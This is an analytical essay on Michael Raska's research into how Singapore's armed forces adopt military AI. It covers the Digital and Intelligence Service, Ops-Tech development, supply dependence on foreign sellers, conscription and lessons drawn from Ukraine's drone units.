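# Michael Raska on Military AI in Singapore and Southeast Asia

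## Michael Raska and his view of how armed forces adopt new technology

Michael Raska is an assistant professor at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He studies how armed forces adopt new technology, increasingly defence AI, which covers any military use of artificial intelligence, from logistics and data analysis to targeting and uncrewed vehicles. Throughout his work, he asks why armed forces that can obtain much the same technology end up with very different abilities. He has studied this question closely in Singapore, whose military, the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF), relies largely on conscripts and reservists. He has written far less about the rest of Southeast Asia.

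According to his RSIS biography, Raska took a master's degree at Yonsei University in South Korea, held a fellowship at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and wrote his doctorate in Singapore. His book *Military Innovation in Small States* (2015) uses South Korea, Israel and Singapore as its case studies. He later edited *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023) with Richard Bitzinger, a frequent co-author. Its contributors assess how the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Russia approach military AI, and Raska and Bitzinger open the volume by asking, among other questions, which variables influence adoption. Since 2024 Raska has belonged to the expert advisory group of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, lists him as a senior research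 fellow and as an expert for the commission.

He also works for the institutions he writes about. According to his biography, he has done research and taught for Singapore's Ministry of Defence, for the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which buys and develops technology for the SAF, and for every branch of the SAF, including the Digital and Intelligence Service, the fourth service, created in 2022. Through this work he meets the officers and engineers who have to make new equipment work, and much of what they know is never published. The work may also make him less independent, because a scholar who teaches for a ministry has reason to keep its goodwill, and he may learn things he cannot publish. When he does not mention a problem, readers therefore cannot tell whether he is being discreet or the problem does not exist.

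Devaraj (2026), in *RSIS must help Singapore stay one step ahead*, reported the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, as saying that RSIS's job of giving policymakers deep and candid analysis is never done. Candour with policymakers is different from public criticism, but Raska has offered some of that too. His short RSIS commentary, *The SAF After Next Incarnation* (2019), warned of a growing belief in Singapore that technological superiority decides military effectiveness. He was criticising a way of thinking, however, and named no programme that failed. His accounts of what the SAF is trying to do deserve a good deal of trust, but the absence of failures from his work is only weak evidence that there were none.

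### Buying, adopting and innovating

An engineer who builds the first working model of a drone has invented something. When a defence ministry signs a contract for two hundred of them, it has made a purchase. A small army adopts the drones later, once its units have them, have trained crews and fly them routinely. If the army still sends out patrols, masses its troops and directs its artillery as it did before, it has adopted equipment without innovating.

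Military innovation is a change in how a force fights or organises itself. For example, artillery may get coordinates directly from a drone crew instead of from a patrol sent forward to look. Such changes last when they become part of doctrine, a force's agreed principles for how it fights, because doctrine shapes training, command and the use of equipment.

Raska (2020) drew a less sharp distinction in *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies*, placing innovation on a spectrum from gradual modernisation to abrupt transformation. He described a force's position along three axes and took the phases in the middle row below from the strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken.

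| Axis | Least change | Intermediate | Most change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual path | Emulation: imitating another military's tools and methods | Adaptation: adjusting existing means and methods | Innovation: developing new technologies, tactics, strategies and structures |
| Technological pattern | Speculation: thinking up new ways to solve an operational problem | Experimentation: trying them out in battle laboratories and test units | Implementation: new formations, revised doctrine, money, career paths, field exercises |
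| Organisational change | Exploration: first attempts to build expertise | Modernisation: steady upgrades of existing capabilities | Transformation: a break with past practice that serves long-term strategy |

Wong (2026), in *RSAF trials AI-enabled tools that speed up mission planning*, reported from Exercise Wallaby in Australia that Singapore's air force was testing a decision-support system for helicopter missions. Such software sorts information or proposes options, and a commander decides. The tool cut flight planning from two hours to 20 minutes, and a separate app cut the time needed to coordinate air strikes by up to 80%. The developers, from the air force and DSTA, plan to add machine learning to the helicopter tool. On Raska's axes, this is experimentation aimed at modernisation, because the air force is doing a familiar job faster. Innovation would begin if crews used the saved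 time to fight differently, for instance by planning a new mission while the first was still in the air.

The distinction between buying and innovating may be becoming less clear for some equipment. In RSIS's *Beyond Fast Followership* (June 2026), Kelvin T. Y. Goh argued that users now modify certain systems continuously, so that development and deployment happen together, as they did for front-line units in Ukraine. He thinks fast followership, the practice of letting others pioneer a technology and adopting it soon afterwards, still suits much of defence but may no longer be enough where the speed of adaptation decides who has the advantage. If Goh is right, such a system quickly loses value when the force that bought it cannot keep modifying it.

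### From access to advantage

Large arms manufacturers used to drive most military technology. In *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a 2022 chapter for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Raska observed that firms now develop much of it, including AI, for commercial markets, after which militaries "spin it on" to their own uses. Great powers therefore cannot keep it to themselves. He named Singapore, South Korea and Israel among the advanced small states and middle powers that can develop niche technologies of their own. A 2021 RSIS commentary went further and suggested that even less-developed militaries could gain an edge by choosing particular tools, above all armed drones and underwater vehicles.

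Access is wider but still unequal, and in 2020 Raska wrote that such technologies rarely spread evenly across geopolitical lines. Access also depends on the kind of tool. Following a study by the American research organisation RAND, he lists six kinds of applied AI with military uses: image recognition, language processing, expert systems that recommend actions from rules, planning systems that allocate resources, machine learning, and robotics. A ministry can buy or adapt civilian versions of all six, but no civilian market supplies the connections between one country's own radars, ships and guns, which are central to the rest of his argument.

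In an example from his 2019 commentary, a drone or ground robot spots an enemy tank and sends the coordinates to whichever strike system is available in the rear, which then fires. Raska remarks dryly on how many presentation slides show this as a lightning bolt between two icons. In practice, the drone may belong to one service and the launcher to another. Their data systems have to exchange information in real time, somebody needs the authority to fire on another service's report, and both commanders and conscripts have to trust the machine's data. The force has to establish that authority and trust itself, even if a vendor can sell it the drone and perhaps the data link.

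Trust in military AI requires more than familiarity with the equipment. Raska points to adversarial machine learning, in which an opponent feeds false data to an AI system to mislead it, and suggests that its strategic effects could be more disruptive than those of the AI itself. When this happens, a force that trusts its software too readily is worse off than one that never bought it. People need to know when to overrule the machine, which depends on training and command.

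By 2022 he had reduced the conditions for success to three: sustained funding, organisational expertise (which for him includes a sizeable military and commercial research base) and the institutional agility to carry changes through. He thus still counts money as a condition, but he does not say how much each condition matters relative to the others. Agility is the most problematic of the three, because it cannot explain why a force adopted something successfully if an observer infers it from that success. Raska's list of signs of implementation offers a way to avoid this circularity, since anyone can check in peacetime whether a force has set up new formations, rewritten its doctrine, moved money or opened new career paths.

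He ended the 2019 commentary with what he called the key lesson of past military innovations: "breakthroughs in technology alone will not guarantee successful innovation." This modest claim allows that technology is important, and it leaves open how far a superb organisation could get with mediocre equipment.

### Six waves

The evidence for the claim is mostly historical. Since the 1980s, strategists have argued over a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), the idea that information technology would change warfare abruptly. Raska divides this debate into stages. Soviet thinkers conceived the idea in the early 1980s, and Americans adopted and reworked it a decade later. Technology enthusiasts dominated the debate in the late 1990s. In the early 2000s it broadened into a programme of "defense transformation", and from 2005 onwards, as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued, critics turned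 against it. Throughout, he finds, most forces added digital technology to their existing platforms, and the promises nearly always exceeded what the available technology, organisation and budgets could deliver.

Raska reached a similar conclusion about small states in his book. He found mainly evolutionary change in Israel, Singapore and South Korea, and he attributed the differences between them to how readily each military adapted to changes in its surroundings, how well it found and sustained innovations in particular niches, and its strategic culture. He titled the chapter on the SAF "A Structured Phased Evolution". Neither finding rules out large change over a longer period, since forty years of small improvements can add up, and Raska allows that repeated adaptations may eventually lead to innovation.

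*The Sixth RMA Wave* (November 2020) brought AI into this history. As RSIS summarised it, he argued that an AI-driven revolution in military affairs is under way and that it differs greatly from the earlier waves. In the 2022 chapter, he gives three reasons for the difference. The United States now competes with a peer, China, that can pursue its own AI-driven military change; commercial firms supply the technology; and algorithms may come to shape human decisions in combat. The first two reasons concern how fast and how widely the technology spreads. Only the third concerns how forces will fight, and his wording there is cautious. He asks whether America's rivals can cancel out its gains, and leaves aside whether AI will prove truly revolutionary.

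Raska applies that question to East Asia. In RSIS's *The Contours of Emerging Technologies and Future Warfare* (2022), he wrote that the region has more wealth and hard power than ever but has yet to show that it can use them to keep order. He had already argued in 2020 that defence planners in Japan, South Korea and Singapore have to prepare both for a possible clash between the United States and China, with missiles, submarines and cyber attacks, and for low-level confrontations in which soldiers and civilians crowd the same space. A tool that helps in a missile war may be useless in a stand-off among fishing boats, so a force needs to know which kind of conflict it is buying equipment for. Raska returned to the region in *Emerging Technologies, Defence Innovation & Military Change* (2024), an article for the *Georgetown Journal of Asian Affairs* whose subtitle is a question about how the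 AI wave will change warfare there.

### When one side is far ahead

A sceptic could accept all this and still reply that organisation matters only between rough equals. If one side can see every vehicle its opponent moves and hit it from beyond the opponent's range, the opponent's staff work hardly matters, and the side with better technology can win even if it fights clumsily. The obvious example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition routed the Iraqi army. Raska concedes part of the point. He wrote in 2020 that in theory "and often in practice", better technology means better weapons, which mean more military and political power.

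The Gulf War supports the sceptic's case less than it first appears to. Andrew Futter, who teaches international politics at the University of Leicester, attributes the victory to the combination of information technology, precision weapons and integrated doctrine. Because the coalition had all three, the war cannot show what a force with the same weapons but without the doctrine would have achieved. Futter adds that later military challenges have cast growing doubt on the whole idea of a revolution in military affairs (RMA).

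Raska's work also suggests that a technical lead erodes over time, because rivals study it and look for ways to blunt it. He cites China's efforts to keep American forces away from its coasts as an attempt to negate the American way of projecting power. He thinks the margins of superiority are narrowing. A force that cannot adapt will therefore lose the benefit of its lead.

Raska's theory holds over years and against opponents with the means to respond. It is little help to a weak force that must soon fight a much stronger one. It also assumes that a state will lose its lead in AI as others buy the technology commercially or imitate it. That assumption would fail if a state kept a decisive system to itself. The theory is strongest for forces that can obtain comparable technology.

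### Why Singapore

Singapore is a good case for this theory because it is short of manpower, which gives it a strong reason to use machines in place of soldiers, and it has the money and engineers to get most of the technology it wants. If the SAF still finds AI hard to absorb, lack of access can hardly be the reason.

In 2019 Raska described the SAF's modernisation as a sequence in which the force acquires more capable equipment, sets up units to use it, creates new operational commands, and finally revises training and education. People therefore come last, although his theory treats them as decisive. He traced both Singapore's chief strength and its chief weakness to the SAF's reliance on technical solutions, towards which scarce manpower had pushed it. This reliance had made the SAF excellent at getting separate platforms to work together, but it had also encouraged the faith in technological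 superiority that worried him. He wrote that Singapore's defence establishment had become an adaptive "systems-integrator" rather than a "disruptive innovator".

He offers no figures for this verdict, and it is less damning than it sounds. If the hard part of modern warfare is linking systems together, a good integrator has already solved the technical side. The remaining question is whether commanders and conscripts will change how they fight. In CNA's *Defence technology* (2026), a broadcast report from November, Chan called technological excellence a strategic necessity and said that Singapore must actively look for new military technology, with AI and robotics already advancing faster than militaries can adapt. On Raska's argument, the SAF will benefit from new technology only as fast as it can reorganise around it.

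## Singapore's Digital and Intelligence Service and the organisation of defence AI

The SAF attempted such a reorganisation in 2022, when it created the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS). Raska called this the SAF's most important organisational change in years in *Digital and Intelligence Service* (2022), a Straits Times article from that March. In the few passages quoted on a tutor's blog, The Dark Shadow Shrine, he argued that hostile states use disinformation, espionage, bribery and cyber attacks to weaken a country from within, sometimes in preparation for a military assault. He also pointed to Singapore's lack of strategic depth and shortage of manpower. The threats are a good reason to have specialists in digital defence, but the manpower shortage is a reason to put more technology into every service and does not by itself justify creating a fourth.

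### Why it became a full service

Most of what went into the DIS already existed. According to the *Fact Sheet* (2022) from Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF), dated 2 March, the SAF formed a community of specialists in command, control, communications, computers and intelligence (C4I) in 2012. In 2015 it sent some of them to the Middle East to analyse imagery. The ministry added a Defence Cyber Organisation in 2017 to coordinate cybersecurity across the defence sector. A scheme for conscripts in cyber posts followed in 2018, and a career track for experts in 2019.

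Ng Eng Hen, the defence minister at the time, argued that the existing digital force was too small. The news site Mothership (2022) reported in March that he compared it to a battalion and said the SAF needed a few brigades, perhaps even a division. In an army, a battalion has several hundred people, while a few brigades or a division would have many thousands, though he meant the comparison figuratively.

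A bigger cyber organisation could have met that need, but MINDEF expected the status of a full service to improve recruitment, training and promotion prospects considerably. An officer who specialises in malware may struggle to rise in an army that picks its generals from people who have commanded troops. MINDEF also wanted one organisation that could concentrate on cloud computing, data science and AI.

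Parliament passed the bill on 2 August 2022. According to Mothership, Ng told members that the change was militarily significant, but he also presented it as one more step in the SAF's continuous improvement since 1965. On Raska's axes, a new formation with its own career paths is a clear sign of implementation, though it does not yet show that the SAF fights differently.

### What the DIS does

MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022) for the service's inauguration on 28 October 2022 described a headquarters, four commands and a technology centre. The Joint Intelligence Command provides early warning and intelligence, with one group for imagery and another for counter-terrorism. A second command ran the SAF's communications and computer networks and defended them against cyber attack. The Digital Defence Command develops electronic protection, which shields people and equipment from electronic attack,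 and psychological defence, which aims to make SAF personnel more resilient. A training command was to follow in 2023. The Digital Ops-Tech Centre is the part most concerned with AI. It trains specialists in data science and AI and works on projects with the SAF's operational units.

Conscripts do some of this work. Those who join the Digital Work-Learn Scheme serve for four years, write software and AI applications for real operations, and earn half the credits for a degree at Nanyang Technological University. Reservists with useful civilian skills can ask to serve in the DIS.

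The DIS has a wider job than a typical cyber command, which defends networks and sometimes attacks those of an adversary. In RSIS's *The Future of Digital Warfare* (2022), Raska described it as an effort to bring military intelligence, cyber defence, electronic defence and information operations into one branch on a par with the army, navy and air force. It also has to recruit, train and keep its own people, as an army does. DSTA, the procurement agency, by contrast supplies technology that SAF personnel operate.

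The boundary with Singapore's civilian cyber agencies is less obvious. In *SAF Digital and Intelligence Service*, a speech in the August debate, opposition member Giam (2022) asked how the new service would differ from the Cyber Security Agency. MINDEF later described the DIS as the lead on cybersecurity within the defence sector, with a duty to support the civilian agency when required. Giam also raised a possible conflict, since a military service that discovers an unknown flaw in common software may want to keep it secret for use against an adversary, while everyone else in Singapore needs the manufacturer to fix it. He proposed a formal procedure, modelled on the American one, for deciding which flaws to disclose.

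In March 2025 the DIS set up two commands, as Yong (2025) reported in *DIS sets up two commands to counter cyber threats*, an article for the SAF's magazine, Pioneer. One of them is the Defence Cyber Command. Cyber defence had previously shared a command with the running of the networks, so the new name suggests that the SAF now treats it as a job in its own right. In *Rethinking Singapore's Defence Innovation in a Multipolar World* (2025), Raska called the new command, together with more investment in drones and defences against them, a significant step.

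### More than operational need

Raska's chapter "Reimagining Defense Innovation" gives a general account of Singapore's defence AI. It appears in *The Very Long Game* (2024), a collection of studies of 25 countries edited by Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky. He argues that the SAF's future operational requirements, wider technological innovation and the needs of defence management all drive the country's thinking. For example, a ministry short of recruits may want software to schedule repairs or reduce staff work, even if no commander has asked for a new weapon.

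Raska considers sustaining the technology through shared use across Singapore's military and civilian organisations perhaps more important. AI is harder to sustain than most equipment. For example, a program that recognises vehicles in drone video can lose accuracy when the air force fits a new camera or an opponent changes its camouflage. Someone then has to collect new images, retrain the program and test it again, for as long as the force relies on it. Few armed forces could employ enough engineers to maintain every system alone, so a network of agencies, universities and companies has military value even when it is not building anything new.

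Raska also holds that policy on responsible AI influences what Singapore develops. The stated aim is AI that is responsible, reliable, robust and safe. His claim could mean that the rules change what engineers build, or only that engineers have to justify each project in those terms. A project stopped or redesigned because of the rules would be the best evidence for the first reading.

Raska places these rules within Ops-Tech, Singapore's practice of having military operators and defence engineers develop capabilities together. He describes it as combining operational understanding, technical expertise and a collaborative culture. Planning draws on the military, government agencies and, increasingly, private technology companies. His examples of the results come from digitisation, robotics and sensors in the SAF's transformation plans for 2040.

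### Ops-Tech from a need to a working system

Software that DSTA wrote for an air force command post shows how this can work. It was needed because drones send back more video than people can watch closely, and by the time somebody has spotted a vehicle and arranged a strike, the vehicle may have moved.

Operators and engineers first have to turn that complaint into tasks that a computer can do. Shephard Media's *Singapore employs more AI in air force command post* describes two such tasks. One program automatically finds and marks moving and stationary targets in video from Heron 1 drones. Another predicts where the moving targets will be next from their speed, the terrain and their possible routes, which helps planners judge when to act. An engineer working alone might have stopped at detection, because it is the familiar problem in image recognition, whereas the prediction is useful only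 to somebody who knows how long a strike takes to arrange.

The intended users then try the software. The air force first used it in a wargame during Exercise Forging Sabre in Idaho. Such trials help most when the developers are present. If an operator complains that the program keeps marking farm machinery, an engineer can see the mistake and start correcting it. According to Janes, a defence publisher, DSTA places engineers in SAF units at home and on overseas exercises so that they can build, test and refine prototypes quickly.

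Fielding, the last stage, requires more than a successful trial. A unit has to receive the software permanently and train each new intake to use it, commanders have to decide how far to rely on its markings, and somebody has to maintain it. A first use in an exercise cannot show that any of this has happened. Success in Idaho also doesn't guarantee success over a jungle or a dense city, because image-recognition programs often do worse on scenes unlike their training data.

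Raska thinks the Ops-Tech process is too slow. In RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), he urged the SAF and DSTA to streamline and revise it so that concepts become capabilities sooner. He also wanted more "sandbox" environments in which front-line units can build and test their own solutions. This is in slight tension with the chapter, which treats Ops-Tech as a strength. The two views are compatible if operators and engineers cooperate well but still have to take each project through a long procedure.

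### The fusion hub

In the same commentary, which is mostly about drones, Raska's main proposal for the DIS is that it become a "fusion hub" where coders and engineers work with psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, behavioural strategists and red-teamers (people who play the adversary to expose weaknesses). He argues that the DIS is well placed for this because it can combine live drone video, cyber operations, AI analysis and work against hostile disinformation. The hub's purpose would be to understand how adversaries perceive events and make decisions under stress, and to influence them, including by deception.

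The reason for mixing the professions is clearest in defence. Software can show that a thousand social media accounts are coordinating their posts, but it takes someone who knows the language and the community to say whom the messages are meant to anger and why they might succeed.

Raska's 2025 proposal had precedents. MINDEF's *Committee of Supply Debate 2022* (2022) had already listed psychology, linguistics, anthropology and geography beside data science among the specialisms of the future service. According to Mönch's *Digital & Intelligence Service a Fourth Military Branch*, Ng wanted these specialists in order to understand the motives and methods of groups that aim to harm Singapore. When the DIS opened, it was recruiting intelligence experts with backgrounds in psychology and the humanities, and it had a group for psychological defence. Raska goes further by proposing that the specialists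 work in the same place as the engineers and help influence an adversary as well as understand one.

Raska offers little evidence that this would work. The only foreign model he names in the commentary is the Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League, which illustrates fast innovation, not the mixing of engineers with behavioural scientists. Success would also be hard to measure, since an opponent may hesitate for unrelated reasons. In 2022 Giam asked in Parliament what would prevent the DIS from turning its capabilities on citizens, and he suggested confidential reports to a cross-party parliamentary committee. The case for such a check would be stronger if the DIS came to resemble Raska's hub, because it would then be better at influencing people.

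### Announced, tested and fielded

By 2026 Singapore had enlisted many of the partners that Raska's chapter describes. Tech Wire Asia reported that the DIS signed a memorandum with AI Singapore, the national AI programme, in 2023. In March 2025 MINDEF, DSTA and DSO National Laboratories, the defence research organisation, announced a partnership with the French company Mistral AI, according to Defensemirror.com's *Singapore's Defence Ministry Partners with France's Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025). The partners are adapting Mistral's existing language models and building new "mixture-of-experts" models, which save computing power by using only some of their parts for each request. Roy Chan, a deputy chief executive of DSTA, said such partnerships were needed because Singapore has limited resources and AI has many uses, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees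 more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*.

The table gives the most advanced stage for which there is public evidence, because these announcements are easily mistaken for working systems. The text of Mistral AI's *MINDEF augments decision support capabilities with Mistral* (2026), published in April, describes partners who are still developing the models, although the headline reads as if they were already in service.

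| Project | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum between the DIS and AI Singapore (2023) | Cooperation on AI | Agreement |
| Anduril's Lattice for Mission Autonomy | Software for robotic and autonomous systems | Agreement to demonstrate it for the air force |
| Mistral models (announced 2025) | Decision support, including mission planning | In development |
| Gaia (2025) | DSTA's generative AI assistant | Built, with further tuning planned |
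| Target detection and prediction | Finding and following targets in drone video | Used in an exercise |
| Helicopter planning tool (2026) | Faster flight planning | Tested in an exercise, before the addition of machine learning |
| AI in the national cyber defence exercise (2025) | Defence of critical infrastructure | Used in an exercise |

Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reported the agreement with Anduril, an American defence company, and Malay Mail's *Singapore's DSTA unveils Gaia, a generative AI tool to revolutionise defence capabilities* (2025) covered Gaia. DSTA said it would keep tuning Gaia with actual data so that the tool could support everyday decisions and operations. In the cyber exercise, the DIS and the Cyber Security Agency train other public bodies, and Pioneer reported in November 2025 that AI was central to the exercise.

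None of these projects has been shown to be in routine use by ordinary units. The SAF may well have fielded more than it discloses, because armed forces have good reasons to keep quiet about software that an opponent could try to deceive. A list of domestic projects would also miss AI that arrives inside imported weapons, a route that Heiko Borchert calls "learning by procuring" in his introduction to *The Very Long Game*.

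The projects support Raska's description of a broad network. AI Singapore, for instance, is helping to adapt the Mistral models to local conditions. Two of the seven projects also depend on foreign companies, which shows why he warned in March 2025 about export controls and growing techno-nationalism. If a supplier's government restricted exports, the SAF might lose the updates that keep such software useful.

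### Does a separate service isolate expertise?

Giam supported the creation of the DIS but warned the army, navy and air force against leaving everything digital to it. Raska's work lends the warning some support, because the links between services that he stressed in his 2019 commentary need competent people at both ends. If only the DIS has people who understand the data, an infantry battalion may not notice that the coordinates on its screen are wrong.

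Brigadier-General Lee Yi-Jin, the head of the DIS, argued in March 2023 that mindsets would have been much harder to change if the DIS had been a small part of the army, navy and air force (The Straits Times, *Fourth service can help SAF, commercial sector coexist*, 2023). He hoped that a separate service would allow the military to work with creative industries, whose habits differ from its own. Lee was defending his own organisation, but his reasoning is plausible, because a small digital branch inside an army has to follow the army's rules on rank, postings and promotion.

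Experience abroad suggests that neither leaving AI to the existing services nor setting up specialised bodies guarantees that organisations share what they learn. In *The Very Long Game*, Robert Engen expects Canada's military AI, unless something changes, to consist of small, compartmentalised projects whose teams learn almost nothing from one another. Lauren Kahn finds that American organisations working on AI are often cut off from each other and from the data they need, even though the United States has spent far more on the problem.

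MINDEF took some precautions that make it harder for the DIS to keep its specialists to itself. The DIS's joint departments for intelligence, digital policy and cybersecurity report to both the chief of the DIS and the Chief of Defence Force, who heads the whole SAF. The digital department also works on common technical standards and digital literacy throughout the SAF. However, staff with two superiors may receive conflicting priorities.

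The air force, at least, has so far kept its own expertise. It developed the helicopter planning tool with DSTA, and DSTA's target-detection software had its first trial in an air force command post. Neither project involved the army, where most conscripts serve and where a shortage of specialists would do the most harm. Tools that each service builds separately with DSTA also may not exchange data unless somebody enforces the common standards. South Korea has instead designated pilot units within its military to build expertise in using AI. Raska recommended something similar for Singapore in 2025, when he called for mixed teams of specialists to run experiments in every branch of the SAF, including the DIS.

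## Money, people and doctrine as limits on Singapore's use of AI

Experimental teams in every branch of the SAF would need equipment, engineers to work on it and commanders willing to change their methods when an experiment succeeds. Singapore can pay for the equipment more easily than most states, but Raska treats supply as a serious limit in his recent articles because the country depends on foreign sellers who may deliver late or refuse to sell.

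### A rich buyer in a long queue

Singapore budgeted S$24.93 billion (US$19.5 billion) for defence in 2026, 6.4% more than the revised figure for 2025, according to Nishanth P and Sankar's *Singapore announces defence budget increase*. Almost all of it goes to the SAF, though the total does not show how much the SAF spends on AI. Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing told Parliament in February that he expected defence spending to grow in line with the economy, barring major shocks, and that the government would spend more if it had to (*Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, 2026). He also ruled out alternating between "feast and famine", and steady funding suits AI because software needs maintenance every year.

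A country that imports its AI chips needs another government's permission to buy the best ones, however much it can pay. In March 2025, Raska gave the example of an American scheme that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Japan and Britain, in the first tier, could buy freely, while Singapore and Malaysia, in the second, faced quotas and licensing. Export rules change often, but his argument does not depend on that scheme lasting.

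A country with permission to buy weapons may still have to wait for them. In *In a world rushing for arms, Singapore must 'outsmart the queue'* (October 2025), Raska described a "queue economy of arms" in which a country's place on the production line can determine how well it defends itself. Ukraine's Western backers had delayed some deliveries, withheld some systems and restricted Ukraine's freedom of action. American officials were reportedly debating whether to sell scarce Patriot missiles to Denmark, a NATO ally, or keep them for American troops. Singapore has no such alliance with the United States, so it has less reason to expect a good place in the queue.

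These examples concern products that few countries make, but for many other weapons the choice of sellers is growing. In RSIS's *Considerations for the Evolution of Singapore’s Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026), Martin Novella and Manoj Harjani pointed out that South Korea and Turkey have become major arms producers over the past 20 years, and that civilian technology has made it easier for start-ups to enter fields such as autonomy and cybersecurity. Delays in missile deliveries also do not hold up software updates. This objection is good for drones and complete vehicles but weaker for the parts inside them. For example, the army's Hunter armoured vehicle, which Singapore helped to design, has a German engine and an American main weapon.

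Even when suppliers deliver promptly, Singapore still depends on them. Goh warned in his June 2026 commentary for RSIS that suppliers keep developing a product to suit its main users. If those users are preparing for a war between great powers, each update may suit a small island state a little less, and the product may be hard to replace by the time Singapore notices.

Some of the delay arises within Singapore. In *SM Lee Hsien Loong at DSTA 25th Anniversary Dinner* (2025), the speech that prompted Raska's October article, Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong said DSTA traditionally gathered every requirement, studied every option, negotiated the best price, and delivered systems that hopefully work perfectly from the start, "but more often do not". He wanted the agency to give speed at least equal weight and to accept more risk. DSTA has begun to use block budgets, which generally set money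 aside for a purpose before anyone has chosen the product. According to Shephard Media's *Singapore’s DSTA seeks wider partnerships to advance robotics and AI capabilities*, the agency has also introduced block contracts that cover several suppliers and has paired BeeX, a local maker of underwater robots, with a French company.

Singapore's broader answer is to combine expensive conventional weapons with cheap commercial technology, especially drones and digital tools, which Chan called a "high-low" mix. At the high end, the air force is buying three Gulfstream surveillance aircraft. At the low end, Yong (2026) reported in *SAF to develop “high-low” mix of capabilities* that the SAF used a swarm of more than 50 drones for reconnaissance at Exercise Wallaby in 2025. Uncrewed vessels already patrol the Singapore Strait alongside crewed ones, so at least some of this equipment has moved beyond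 trials. The mix also has to work in defence because, as Chan put it, the SAF cannot fire a missile at every drone.

Cheap equipment reduces the SAF's exposure to the queue, but does little to reduce it for advanced chips or air-defence missiles. The equipment also needs people, and Chan prefers to call such machines "remotely piloted" because "unmanned" wrongly suggests that nobody has to operate them.

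### Engineers and conscripts

Raska has linked innovation to Singapore's shortage of soldiers since at least 2018. According to RSIS's summary of *Singapore's Next-frontier Defence Innovations* (2018), he argued that a shrinking force must find niche technologies, draw ideas from diverse sources and consider "bolder, riskier innovations". In his August 2025 commentary on drones, which RSIS republished from The Straits Times, he proposed putting engineers, software developers and surveillance specialists in the same units as combat soldiers, and rotating people between the armed forces and civilian technology companies.

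He supports these proposals mainly with evidence from Ukraine, where successful drone units recruited gamers and software developers, and gives no figures for vacancies, pay or resignations in Singapore. Officials do treat engineers as scarce. Lee told DSTA it must do its utmost to attract and keep the best ones. Engineers who can write drone software can usually find work at civilian technology companies.

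Singapore needs such engineers to guard against bad purchases as well as to build new tools. Goh argued that a military that only buys finished products gradually loses the ability to judge them. A broken engine is usually obvious, but software can fail silently or only under particular conditions, and he thinks only people who have built software can spot these failures.

Rotations could help because officers would see how a company tests and releases software, while its engineers would learn what soldiers do with it. But a good officer may decide to stay at the company, and a company engineer may learn things that help an employer win the next contract. Lee said the SAF, defence technology organisations and companies were already arranging more of these exchanges, but he did not say how many people took part.

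Conscription makes continuity harder. Full-time service lasts about two years, after which most soldiers return to civilian life and train once or twice a year. Lee said that new drone models, uses and tactics appear in Ukraine every few weeks. If the SAF's own equipment changed every four weeks, a reservist could miss about a dozen changes between annual call-ups. Lee feared that reservists would go to war with equipment they knew was several generations old, with operating systems like those on their phones five years earlier. One of DSTA's remedies is to adapt Razer game controllers, which many reservists presumably already know how to use.

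Yet conscription gives the SAF access to people it could not afford to hire. A reservist who defends a bank's network all year may arrive at training with more current skills than the regular soldiers. Chan told Parliament that the DIS is organising reservists with such skills into teams that match Singapore's critical industries. This is probably the best objection to treating conscription purely as a handicap. It holds for jobs with a close civilian equivalent, but much less for drone tactics or electronic warfare, which few people practise at work.

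Falling birth rates will also put a larger share of conscripts in command, where they will have to decide when to trust the software. According to AsiaOne's *SAF commanders must shoulder greater responsibilities as warfare evolves* (2026), Chan said in November 2026 that conscript cohorts would shrink but that the number of trainee officers and specialists would probably stay much the same, because smaller and more independent units need proportionately more leaders. The DIS inaugurated a training command that same month, according to MINDEF's *Latest Releases*; the ministry had planned in 2022 to set one up in 2023.

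### Ukraine's drone units

Raska wrote the drone commentary after Chan announced that from July 2025 every recruit in basic training would learn to operate and counter drones. He welcomed the policy but did not expect it to be a "game-changer". He thinks the SAF also needs units that keep inventing new ways to use drones. For instance, the air force could use swarms to jam an enemy's electronics, deceive its targeting systems or conceal strike aircraft, and the navy could use uncrewed vessels to help fight for contested waters as well as watch them. Unlike teaching recruits to fly drones, either use would change the SAF's doctrine.

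Raska's main evidence comes from two Ukrainian formations. He writes that the Nemesis Regiment has reportedly flown more than 11,000 sorties, destroying over 1,000 targets and damaging 5,500 more, including over 2,000 artillery systems and about 105 tanks. Magyar's Birds grew from a small reconnaissance team into a brigade under Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader. According to Raska, the forces Brovdi commands make up less than 2% of Ukraine's total but account for over a third of confirmed Russian casualties in recent months.

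Raska names no source for these figures and does not say who confirmed the casualties. Even at face value, the Nemesis figures amount to about one target destroyed for every eleven sorties, and the artillery total must include many guns that were only damaged. Ukraine also ranks its drone units in a league table and gives the best teams priority for supplies, so each unit has a reason to overstate its hits. This system also makes success harder to explain, since a unit may have more hits because it is inventive, because its early hits brought it more drones, or because it recruited unusually able people.

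The way these units work is better evidence for Raska's argument than their scores. Their members change payloads, rewrite software and adjust tactics from day to day. Brovdi's force also has a supply service, nicknamed "Amazon for the Front", which delivers batteries and spare parts within hours. Crews need these supplies to use their modifications, so the service deserves some of the credit Raska gives to creativity.

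In Raska's account, Russia adapted by producing drones on an industrial scale. Its first fibre-optic drone, the KVN, trails a thin cable instead of using a radio link that Ukraine could jam. Such drones made areas far behind the Ukrainian front deadly. Raska argues that because Singapore cannot match Russian production, it has to rely on flexibility and creative thinking.

The contrast is less clear than he suggests. The KVN came from Ushkuynik, a technology accelerator run by volunteers, which sounds more like Ukrainian improvisation than state planning. Lee said that both countries depend on informal workshops and small companies. Russia's success also shows that mass production can be very effective once there is a good design. The war does not show that inventiveness beats numbers, though Singapore may have to be inventive because it is small.

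### Learning without a war

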